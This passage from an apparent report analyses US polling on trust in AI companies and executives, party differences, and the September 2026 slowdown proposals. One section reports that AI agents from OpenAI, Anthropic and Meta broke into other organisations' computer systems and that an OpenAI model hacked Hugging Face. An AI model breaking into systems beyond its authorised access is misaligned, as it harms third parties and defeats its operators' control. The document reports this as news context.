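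A more likely explanation is that Harris takes scores only from people who know the company, and few people know Anthropic. It may well lack a partisan reputation because so few people have a view of it. Laughlin (2026) reports in *The AI Trust Report*, published by the polling firm Morning Consult, that 73% of American adults had no opinion of Anthropic in March and April 2026, compared with 44% for OpenAI. Anthropic's raters are therefore a small group who follow the industry or use its products, and Democrats and Republicans in such a group may resemble each other more than Democrats and Republicans at large.

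Harris's published gaps also don't show whether Republicans' scores rose or Democrats' fell, but Morning Consult's daily tracking provides scores for each party. It asks people whether they trust a brand to do the right thing, and Laughlin averages net trust (the share who trust a brand minus the share who do not) over ten AI brands. Some are companies, such as OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and some are products, such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. For all adults, the average rose from about 6 in January 2025 to 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026. Among Democrats it fell from a peak above 12 in October to 7.4 in April, while among Republicans it held steady near 18, about its mid-2025 level. The gap of more than 10 points is the widest since the series began in January 2025, and it grew over the winter because Democrats lost trust they had recently gained.

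Laughlin links the autumn shift to bad news about AI, including layoffs that technology companies attributed to it and incidents in which chatbots harmed users' mental health or privacy. Party leaders' positions are the usual suggested explanation for why such news would lower trust among Democrats but not among Republicans.

The report's party figures for March and April 2026 combined do not match its trend line. The combined table puts Democrats at 10.9, Republicans at 18.8 and independents at 5.9. If Democrats stood at 7.4 in April, they would have needed about 14.4 in March to average 10.9, which is higher than the reported October peak. The table and the trend line must use different calculations, perhaps different sets of brands or weights. The party gap in spring 2026 was therefore between about 8 and 11 points, and the size of the Democratic fall is less certain than it appears from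 the 7.4 figure alone.

The same table shows that independents trust AI brands less than either party does. They were also the group most likely to expect a negative impact on the country in Annenberg's summer wave, at 46%. Net trust differs more by opinion of Trump than by party. It was 19.2 among those who approve of him and 7.1 among those who disapprove, a gap of 12 points, compared with 8 by party.

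Net trust in AI brands can be positive even when most people lack confidence in companies, partly because Morning Consult lets people say they have no opinion, and 58% did for the average AI brand. Answers also depend on whether people are asked about a brand or the industry, since a Gemini user can think well of Gemini and still distrust the industry that produced it. In a separate survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, Laughlin found that net trust in "AI companies" as a category to use AI responsibly was −14.

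### What the 44% figure means

Axios also reports that 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats say their opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year. These figures measure change in opinion, not the share of each party that views AI favourably. The 44% would include Republicans who detested AI last year and merely dislike it now, but not lifelong enthusiasts whose opinion has not changed.

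Questions about where Republicans stand mostly give lower figures. In Annenberg's summer wave, 22% of Republicans expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 36% a negative one. In February, YouGov (2026) found that a minority in every party had a fair amount or a great deal of trust in AI, though that minority was larger among Republicans. In another YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, however, 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively. YouGov points out that people are generally more hopeful about their own lives than about the country, so this result is a poor guide to Republicans' overall view of AI.

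The 44% also comes without the share of Republicans whose opinion became more negative. If that share were 40%, the party's overall opinion would have barely changed. People also had to remember what they thought a year ago, and someone who likes AI now may assume that their opinion has improved. Repeated surveys avoid this problem because people give only their current opinion each time. The one that covers nearly the same twelve months found that Republicans' trust fell.

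### The Gallup–Bentley surveys

Gallup and Bentley University survey American adults about business every spring, using Gallup's probability panel. Since 2023 they have asked, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" People can answer a lot, some, not much or not at all. Like Pew's question, this one covers banks and supermarkets as well as OpenAI, but it is only about using AI, while Pew's is also about developing it.

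| % of all adults | May 2023 | Apr–May 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 21 | 23 | 31 | 27 |
| AI does more harm than good | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |

Trust rose by 10 points in two years, and by 2025 it had risen in every major demographic group (Gallup, 2025). The shift was mostly from outright distrust to milder doubt. The share who did not trust businesses at all fell from 38% to 28%, and Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that only 3% trusted them "a lot" in 2025.

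The improvement stopped in May 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust fell to 27% and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose almost back to its 2023 level. Republicans were still the most trusting party group, but their trust fell the most, from 41% to 35%.

Republicans' trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, and their lead over the rest of the country shrank from about 14 points to about 11, according to an estimate based on Gallup's results. The estimate assumes that Republicans, without leaners, are 30% of the sample. The other 70% of adults must then have averaged about 27% in 2025, when the national figure was 31%, and about 24% in 2026, when it was 27%. If AI were dividing the parties more every year, Republicans' trust should have risen, or at least held up, over those twelve months while everyone else's fell.

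Neither change is large enough to be strong evidence of a real shift. The 2025 survey interviewed 3,007 people and had a margin of error of 2.8 points, and the 2026 survey interviewed 3,270, according to Gallup (2026). The national fall of 4 points is only just outside the margin of error for a change between the two surveys. With about 900 Republicans interviewed each year, the margin for a change among them is about 7 points, so their 6-point drop could be chance. The results do support the weaker claim that Republicans did not become more trusting between the springs of 2025 and 2026, which is enough to rule out a steady Republican warming towards AI.

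The results are easier to reconcile with Pew's when the survey dates are compared. Pew compares August 2024 with February 2026 and has no reading in between. Republicans could have gained a good deal of confidence in the first nine months of that period, as Trump took office and Gallup recorded trust rising everywhere, and then lost only some of it. Morning Consult's finding that Republican trust was flat from mid-2025 fits this about as well as Gallup's small decline.

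The results for Democrats are harder to reconcile. Pew found Democrats less confident in 2026 than in 2024, but Gallup found the whole public slightly more trusting, at 27% against 23%, and Republicans probably don't account for all of that difference. The wording of the questions may explain the conflict. A question about companies that "develop and use" AI probably brings OpenAI or Meta to mind, while one about businesses that use it could equally well suggest a local dentist's booking system. If so, Democrats have turned against the firms that make AI more than against the ones that buy it. The Harris scores for OpenAI also suggest this.

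### Polarisation, sorting or general decline

Up to 2023, opinion in both parties shifted from excitement towards worry. The share giving the middle answer to Pew's question fell from 45% to 36%, but the excited share also fell, from 18% to 10%, so this was a general decline in enthusiasm rather than polarisation. From 2023 to 2025 the party gap on worry closed, which is the opposite of both issue polarisation and sorting.

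Confidence in companies looks like sorting, and the nationwide answers to Pew's question provide the evidence. Under issue polarisation, people would have abandoned the moderate answers for the extreme ones. Pew's respondents did nothing of the kind:

| Confidence in U.S. companies, % of all adults | Aug 2024 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 2 |
| Quite a bit | 6 | 6 |
| Some | 24 | 25 |
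| Not too much | 39 | 38 |
| None | 20 | 21 |
| Not sure | 8 | 6 |

The two moderate answers, "some" and "not too much", add up to 63% in both years. The national spread of views was nearly the same at both dates, although Democrats became less trusting and Republicans more so. One or both parties could still have become more extreme, with the changes cancelling out nationally, but there is no sign of this in the totals.

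The movement was also small. In 2024, 59% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans had little or no confidence in companies. If the parties were equal in size and nobody changed their mind, reaching the 2026 figures would require about one in fifteen members of each party to switch within 18 months, with confident Democrats becoming Republicans and doubtful Republicans becoming Democrats. It is much more plausible that people stayed in their parties and changed their answers, which would take no more people. The parties are still far from divided into a confident one and a doubtful one, since most members of both lack confidence in companies.

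Some of the Democratic shift may have little to do with AI. In January, Axios (2026) reported Gallup's finding that 37% of Americans saw big business as the greatest future threat to the country, up from 26% in 2016. Democrats and independents accounted for the rise. Big business ranked behind big government and ahead of big labour.

People switching parties cannot alone explain the change in answers about the government's regulation of AI. If nine doubtful Republicans out of every 100 changed places with nine trusting Democrats, Republicans would reach their 2026 figure of 61%, but Democrats would be at 63% instead of their actual 74%. At least 11 in every 100 Democrats must therefore have given a different answer from the one they gave in 2024. They may not have changed their view of regulation, since a new administration was now responsible for it. Besides the reversal between the parties,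 confidence fell nationally, with the share who had no confidence at all in the government rising from 21% to 26%.

Attitudes toward AI have also cooled more generally since the middle of 2025, in addition to the party differences. Gallup's figures on trust and harm both worsened, and Laughlin found that the share of adults who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Pew's measure of worry rose only from 50% to 52% over roughly the same months, so people seem to have lost trust in AI more than they have grown worried about its spread.

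Annenberg's panel asked the same people the same questions about four months apart, and it is the only one of these surveys to report how individuals changed. Their expectations of harm to the country barely changed on average (−1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 2.3). But the correlation between a person's first and second answers about AI's impact was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. Many people changed their answers somewhat, in both directions, and the changes cancelled out. With opinions this changeable, the party gaps could easily widen again or close.

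## Opinion of AI executives and of the aims they state

People's opinion of an AI company depends partly on their opinion of the person who runs it and of the purpose that person claims for it. Pollsters ask about executives and their stated aims less often than about companies, and have seldom repeated a question, so the results describe opinion in 2026 better than they describe change over time. Most Americans are suspicious of the executives' motives, though many do not know who the executives are.

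### Which executives people know

Nearly every American knows who Elon Musk is, but almost a third do not know Sam Altman, whose company makes the most widely used chatbot. In April 2026 the survey firm Verasight asked 2,000 adults for their opinion of several technology executives and let them answer that they were not familiar with the person. *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) reports the results for Musk, and *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) reports those for Altman. Four months earlier, Tech Oversight polled registered voters about Altman and Mark Zuckerberg.

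| Executive | Poll | Favourable | Unfavourable | Neither | Not familiar or no opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Verasight, April 2026 | 34 | 47 | 16 | 2 |
| Altman | Verasight, April 2026 | 18 | 28 | 24 | 31 |
| Altman | Tech Oversight, December 2025 | 26 | 30 | not offered | 44 |
| Zuckerberg | Tech Oversight, December 2025 | 33 | 49 | not offered | 18 |

Musk and Altman had similar net favourability in April, at −13 and −10, but opinions of Musk are stronger. About 52% of adults have a "very" favourable or "very" unfavourable opinion of him, compared with 23% for Altman. Strong feelings on both sides are normal for someone who campaigned for a president. Verasight did not weight its sample of 2,000 by party or past vote, so a few too many Democrats or Republicans would distort Musk's rating much more than Altman's.

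Altman's favourable share was 8 points lower in Verasight's April poll than in Tech Oversight's December poll, probably because people who mildly approved of him could answer "neither" in the Verasight poll but not in the Tech Oversight one. His unfavourable share was nearly the same in both. One poll also surveyed adults and the other registered voters.

The best evidence of a party divide over Altman is indirect. Republicans now give OpenAI a much better reputation score than Democrats do, and Axios singled out "Sam Altman's OpenAI" as the leading case of a general trend. Altman and Zuckerberg have also appeared with Trump in public, which gives voters a reason to think better or worse of them depending on whether they like Trump. Tech Oversight reminded poll respondents of a White House dinner that both executives attended in September 2025 and asked what they thought of such events. In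 response, 42% said the events gave technology companies undue influence, while 35% said they gave policymakers a chance to hear the industry's concerns. In the same poll, 54% thought the administration was too close to "Big Tech" and 26% did not.

### A choice between "trust" and "don't trust"

In August 2026, CNBC and the research company Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. The question was "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). Most respondents distrusted every executive. The trust shares below come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026).

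| Executive | Company | Trust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31 |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, which now includes xAI | 30 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia, the chip maker | 26 to 29 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir (chairman) | 21 |
| Alex Karp | Palantir (chief executive) | 19 |

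Palantir supplies data and AI systems to the American military and immigration authorities, which may explain why its two leaders came last. The ranking of the executives between Altman and Pichai means little because a sample of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points.

Press reports of the poll give different figures for distrust of Altman. Gizmodo's *Tech CEOs Overwhelmingly Distrusted by Young* gives about 75%, while Wilkins reports 69%. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because it and TechSpot's 31% trust add up to exactly 100, as do the two reports' figures for Thiel, Musk, Zuckerberg and Karp. Gizmodo rounded most of its numbers to the nearest five.

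These totals of 100 also mean that nobody counts as undecided. Someone who had never heard of Altman had to pick "trust" or "don't trust", and most people in that position will pick "don't trust". Verasight's figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If young adults feel about Altman as all adults do, and if people who like him trust him and people who dislike him don't, then 18% trust him, 28% distrust him, and 55% have no view. For CNBC to get 31% and 69%, about a quarter of the people with no view must have chosen "trust" and the rest "don't trust". On these assumptions, 41 of Altman's 69 points of distrust come from people with no opinion of him.

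The same calculation does not work for Musk. Verasight found that 47% dislike him and 19% have no view. If everyone without a view had chosen "don't trust", the total would be 66%, still below CNBC's 70%. Either young adults view Musk less favorably than older adults do, or some people who like him do not trust him with AI. The two-way question makes Musk and Altman look equally distrusted, at 70% and 69%, although far more adults actively dislike Musk than Altman.

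Amodei's low position probably also reflects how few people know him. In the Harris Poll's ranking, where people rate only companies they know, Anthropic finished far above OpenAI. In CNBC's poll, where respondents had to rate every executive, Amodei finished 7 points behind OpenAI's chief executive. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the order, because Nadella is not especially famous and ranked first. Respondents may have been thinking of Microsoft, whose software many of them used at school.

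Pollsters can avoid the problem of unknown names by asking about executives as a group. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, does this for "major AI companies". Answers will still depend on whom people picture, most likely Musk. Distrust of the group goes back to at least August 2023, when 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves, according to a YouGov poll for AIPI that the consumer group Public Citizen cites. Biden was president then, and few people outside the industry had strong feelings about Altman.

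### What the companies say they want

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, describes its aim in similar words. Microsoft says it wants to help every person and organisation achieve more, and Musk founded xAI with the stated aim of understanding the universe. In 2025 Zuckerberg set Meta the goal of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

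Anthropic puts safety first. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* reports that Amodei has argued that a responsible company should try to reach the most powerful AI first, with strict safeguards, so that more reckless firms do not. This is partly an argument for racing, though against careless rivals rather than China, the competitor other executives cite. Huang has said that Americans' low trust in AI is contributing to an innovation gap in China's favor. Karp ties AI to military strength and says that without the link to national security, companies would struggle to explain to Americans why they should put up with the disruption.

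OpenAI's stated aim has attracted the most suspicion, because the company changed its structure while continuing to state the same aim. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that said it would work for humanity without needing to make a financial return. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, with a cap on investors' profits. In late 2024 it proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees and others objected, the attorneys general of California and Delaware looked into the plan, and OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge. That October, OpenAI completed a reorganisation that removed the cap on profits and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept roughly a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.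 Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued over the change in structure.

Critics of OpenAI can reasonably cite this history as a reason not to take a company's mission at face value, but it probably had little effect on the wider public. In Laughlin's tracking, net trust in AI brands rose for most of 2025, while the dispute was in the news, and started to fall only afterwards. The reorganisation also gave Republicans no obvious reason to think better of OpenAI, so it cannot explain the gap between the parties.

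### Whether people believe the companies

The most direct evidence on motives comes from CBS News (2026), which asked 2,064 adults in May 2026 whether AI companies and developers were trying to encourage AI's use for each of four purposes. The table gives the percentage who answered yes for each.

| AI companies are trying to… | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
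| Give themselves more power | 78 | 83 | 77 | 75 |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78 | 83 | 79 | 71 |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71 | 70 | 68 | 79 |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68 | 65 | 62 | 76 |

Many people must have believed both the flattering and the unflattering accounts of the companies' aims. The 78% who said the companies want power and the 71% who said they want scientific advances add up to 149%, so at least 49% said both. The same arithmetic gives a minimum of 53% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

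The party gaps range from 8 to 12 points. With about 600 people in each party, and allowing for CBS News's weighting, the margin of error on each gap is about 6 points, so the differences are probably real but may be smaller or larger than measured. Republicans are more willing than Democrats to believe the companies have good intentions, but they are nearly as sure that the companies want power.

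This seems inconsistent with Republicans' greater confidence in the companies, but another question in the same poll suggests an explanation. On that question, 52% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said government policy would certainly or probably make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways. A person can think an industry is greedy and still feel safe if a government they trust is watching it. Republicans who think this way would be less worried about OpenAI than Democrats are, even if they thought no better of Altman.

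CBS gave people no way to say they were unsure, which probably inflated the figures for both flattering and unflattering motives. In April 2025, Quinnipiac asked whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests, and let them answer that they did not know enough. Quinnipiac (2025) found that 54% chose this answer, 37% said the leaders did not represent their interests, and 5% said they did. Among people with a view, about seven times as many said no as yes. More people had formed a view by 2026, but CBS's 78% surely includes some who would have told Quinnipiac they did not know enough.

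People can also believe an executive's warning and distrust the executive. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the consultancy Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults open-ended questions and recorded their spoken answers, a method described in its *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026). One question told respondents of a warning by Musk about the dangers of AI. The firm's *Focus Poll* (2026) reports that many found the warning convincing, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. These views are compatible, since Musk is building the technology he calls dangerous. The exact shares depend on how researchers chose to sort the spoken answers into categories.

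### Whether people want the goals

Very few Americans want companies to build superintelligence as soon as they can. In a June 2026 AIPI poll, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should hold off from building AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control of it, and 8% disagreed. Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed at almost the same rate. Human Statement's *AI Principles* (2026), a poll for a campaign that wants humans to keep control of AI, tested a stricter condition, a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. Agreement was lower, at 69%, and 24% were not sure. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers had proved it safe.

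All three sponsors want tighter control, and two of the three figures come from asking people whether they agree with a statement, which tends to increase agreement. Even so, with only 8% or 9% disagreeing, a hidden majority in favour of racing ahead is unlikely. Voters who want proof of control first have not rejected the technology, and a company could say that it also aims to prove control first.

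Beating China is a less popular goal than Trump and some executives assume. In December 2025, 8 in 10 voters told Fox News they preferred a careful approach to AI, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In September 2026, AP-NORC asked adults to rate the importance of several government goals separately, without choosing between them. About 8 in 10 rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, according to Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, Ortutay and Sanders report.

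Voters care about international rivalry over AI when it means denying technology to an opponent. In AIPI's poll, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI out of the hands of America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized giving developers the freedom to innovate. Democrats chose the first option slightly more often than Republicans (77% to 74%). But when AIPI asked people to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly and conducting more active safety reviews, 69% chose the reviews, including 62% of Republicans. After hearing that China might press ahead without restrictions, more people supported shared safety standards with other countries than opposed them (55% to 26%). The margin was narrower among Republicans (49% to 33%).

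People are also reluctant to let the companies choose the goals. AIPI's respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support for company-led standards was 23% among Democrats and 25% among Republicans. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how the most advanced AI is developed, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific bodies. In CNBC's poll of young adults, 40% wanted the federal government to set the rules, 36% wanted an independent expert body to do so, and 8% wanted no regulation.

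### The slowdown proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, leading AI companies called for a slowdown that most voters said they wanted. In the preceding months, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' computer systems. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a more moderate pace of development and new regulation. By the end of that weekend, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had endorsed a potential pause, and stock markets around the world dipped on the Monday. Olson (2026) judged in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that the agreement would lead to little quick action because hardly anyone trusted the companies that had made it.

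Trump rejected the idea at once. He told journalists that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Other critics focused on what the companies stood to gain.

If all companies had to stop developing models more powerful than today's, the leading laboratories would benefit, because they would go on selling the best models available and challengers would have no way to overtake them. Regulation could strengthen this position, since a large company can afford tests and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, has repeatedly used the phrase to dismiss calls for oversight, and Olson reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have both pointed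 to the leaders' incentive to freeze their position.

Anthropic's finances gave the critics more material. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and by mid-September it was about to file for an initial public offering at a reported valuation of $2 trillion. Axios had already argued in the spring that calling a product immensely powerful and dangerous implies that only a few companies can build it safely, which is a good message for investors. In the same article, Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such talk part fundraising, along with some self-justification and probably a little ego.

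The critics also doubted that anyone independent would check the companies' work. Anthropic suggested METR, which tests AI models, as a possible outside evaluator, but sceptics objected to financial and personal ties between the two. Olson notes that many safety research groups employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff and accept free use of the companies' models.

The companies' defenders answer that the warnings are sincere. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and Olson writes that its employees, including Amodei, honestly believe their product could destroy humanity. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives say their concern is genuine. Frightening the public is also a poor way to win customers, and it invites regulation, which most industries try to avoid. Sacks himself complained that the executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

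Gavin Baker, a technology investor who opposes putting AI in the hands of a few people, said that Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. Both can be true, so Amodei's motives are a poor guide to whether the policy is good. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. In August, after one of its models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities, TechSpot reports. That decision lost OpenAI sales without holding back its competitors. A company gives up much less by endorsing a pause that would bind everyone. But OpenAI had just caused a public security breach and also had legal and reputational reasons for caution, so even its decision to slow the release is not conclusive evidence.

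The accusation that the companies want to lock in their lead fits some of the four better than others. A freeze preserves the ranking on the day it starts, which helps the leader but costs the fourth-place company its chance to catch up. All four endorsed the pause anyway. Critics can reply that the four would still gain over everyone below them, especially the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But critics such as Huang and Nadella have interests too. Both have championed open-weight models, which are usually cheaper and which businesses can adapt with their own data. Chinese start-ups make most of the best ones, and a pause without China's cooperation could lead Washington to restrict those models.

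In the following weeks, pollsters asked about the goal but not about the companies' sincerity. The closest they came to measuring opinion of the executives was a poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group that Alex Bores founded after losing a race for Congress in which the AI industry had opposed him. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. The alternative was so unattractive that few people would have chosen it in any month. In October, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) said that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. Voters who hold this view could still believe that Amodei meant what he wrote.

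The goal itself was popular. Hendrix brings together the following polls, of which only Fox's predates the proposals.

| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | AI is moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Companies should stop or slow down | 55 | 68 | 41 | 27 |
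| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow down until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77 | not published | not published | |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 | 23 |

Quinnipiac's figure is 22 points higher than CBS's. The main reason is probably that Quinnipiac's question included a phrase about evaluating safety, which gave the slowdown a purpose and an end point. With that wording, 30% were willing to stop development altogether, compared with 12% in CBS's poll.

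The party gap was 10 points in January and between 22 and 27 points after the proposals. The pollsters used different questions, but YouGov's polls on the speed of AI allow a closer comparison. Their party gap grew from 9 points in May to 23 in October, because the share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast rose by 5 points and the share of Republicans who did fell by 9. If each party made up about a third of the October sample of 1,381 voters, and the May sample was similar, the margin of error on that change is about 10 points. The wider gap also matches YouGov's September finding that Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI "very serious". Because several polls show a similar change, a real shift over the summer is now a better explanation for the wider gap than the word "risks".

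The share of voters who thought AI was moving too fast stayed about the same between May and October, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart. The average across Democrats, Republicans and independents was about 71% in May and 72% in October. Four of the companies that build the most powerful AI had asked for a slower pace, and the president had refused.

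## How party leaders' positions move their supporters

When Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, he gave Republicans what political scientists call a party cue, a signal from a leader about which position supporters should take. Few voters have time to study AI policy, and copying a politician whose judgement they usually share is an easy way to form an opinion. If many Americans do this, what politicians say could widen or narrow the party gap in trust even if the companies' behavior doesn't change.

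### From a leader's statement to a poll answer

The best-known account of how party leaders influence their supporters' opinions is political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed opinions on particular issues. When asked, they form an answer mostly from whatever ideas come to mind most easily. Political leaders influence which ideas those are because the media report what leaders say.

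Zaller's model has three steps: receive, accept and sample. According to the teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people who follow an issue closely are the most likely to hear and understand (receive) a message about it. They resist a message that clashes with their existing leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. A party label can give them that knowledge. For example, a Democrat may find an argument for building AI faster sensible until she learns that it comes from Trump. When answering a poll, people draw on a sample of the ideas they have accepted, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

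Suppose Carol, the invented Republican bookkeeper in Ohio, has picked up five ideas about AI companies, four unfavourable and one favourable, and answers a pollster with whichever comes to mind first. Her chance of giving a favourable answer is one in five. Over the next year she hears Trump and his allies praise the industry, and three of their points stick. Four of her eight ideas are now favourable, so her chance rises to one in two, although she worries about her daughter's prospects as much as ever. Her neighbour, a Democrat, starts with the same five ideas and hears the same praise, but accepts none of it because she knows it comes from Trump and his allies. She accepts two criticisms from Democratic politicians, and her chance falls to one in seven. The two women's chances of giving a favourable answer were equal at the start and are now 36 percentage points apart.

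The neighbour ignored Trump and listened to her own side rather than reacting against him. Opponents need do no more than that for Zaller's model to hold. On some subjects, though, people do react against the other party. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two experiments that randomly varied which party backed an invented free-trade agreement. Support for the agreement fell when people learned that the other party favoured it, just as it did when they learned that their own party opposed it.

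Zaller later narrowed his claim in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. He stands by the three steps but says his earlier book gave too little weight to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape. A clerk whose employer has replaced half her department with software probably has such an opinion.

### Following Trump in both directions

A poll in which Republicans agree with Trump cannot show whether he changed their views, since people also choose leaders they already agree with. Barber and Pope (2018) avoided this problem in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* by using issues on which Trump had taken contradictory positions. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, they surveyed 1,300 Americans and split them at random into three groups. One group answered questions on abortion, guns, the minimum wage and other issues with no mention of Trump. Before answering, the second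 group read that Trump had taken the liberal side of each issue, and the third read that he had taken the conservative side.

Many people who read a position attributed to Trump moved towards it. Those most likely to move were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. They moved towards his liberal positions as well as his conservative ones, whereas conservatives acting on principle should have moved only towards the conservative ones.

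The finding that people who knew little were easily swayed seems to contradict Zaller, who expects messages to reach attentive people first. But the experiment showed everyone Trump's position. Outside a survey, people who ignore politics may never hear what the president thinks of AI.

In a follow-up, *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023), Barber and Pope asked 978 people how much they cared about 20 issues. Some weeks later they asked for their opinions on the issues, again with or without a statement of Trump's position. They scored support for the liberal side as 1, opposition as −1 and "don't know" as 0. Among Republicans who did not care about an issue at all, a liberal statement by Trump raised the average score by 0.32, as if 16 in every 100 had switched from opposing to supporting. Among Republicans who cared very much, the rise was 0.22, or 11 in 100. Barber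 and Pope conclude that caring weakens such a cue by about 30%, although the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap a good deal. Conservative statements showed the opposite pattern, moving Republicans who cared very much by 0.18 and having no clear effect on those who did not care.

Trump's preference for leaving AI unregulated is ordinary Republican policy, so Republicans who care about the subject might adopt it most readily. His friendship with Silicon Valley is newer for the party, since Democrats long viewed technology firms more favorably than Republicans did.

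Arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader takes the opposite position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* reports a large experiment on 24 issues, with Trump and Biden as the leaders. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments moved them as much as they would have if the leader's position had not been mentioned. Bad news about AI could therefore lower Republicans' trust while Trump's enthusiasm raises it, which may be why Gallup found their trust slipping in 2026.

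### The administration's signals, and when opinion moved

Until about 2022, American politicians gave voters few cues about AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support for AI regulation in both parties. Neither party had an established position, and sponsors could steer a bill towards a subject the parties were not already fighting over. Only about 2% of the legislators they wrote to replied, so the survey may overstate interest in the subject, but the case studies support its findings. Agreement became harder as lobbying became better organised and legislators turned from mild measures to firmer ones.

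Trump's second administration gave a much clearer signal. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes the president as "all-in on AI as a politician could be". In July 2025 the White House published an action plan that opposed regulating AI, and in December Trump acted against state AI laws. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the December action clarified where each party's factions stood. Executives also moved closer to the president during this period. Altman, who had once compared Trump to Hitler and gave $200,000 towards Biden's re-election in 2024, later gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

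In July 2025 Trump also sent the opposite signal by signing an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to avoid models with a left-wing slant. It gave Republicans a reason to distrust the same companies whose executives he was inviting to dinner. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (LLMs, large language models, are the software behind chatbots), asked people around the turn of 2026 whether ChatGPT was politically biased. Among those who had read no warning about bias, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that it was biased against their party. Yet a few weeks later Harris found that OpenAI had a much better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats. Either Trump's friendliness toward the companies influenced Republicans more than the order did, or people judge a company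 separately from its chatbot.

If cues from party leaders created the party gap, opinion should have moved soon after the strongest cues. The table lists the main cues alongside the polls described earlier.

| Signal | Date | What polls recorded | Fit with the cue account |
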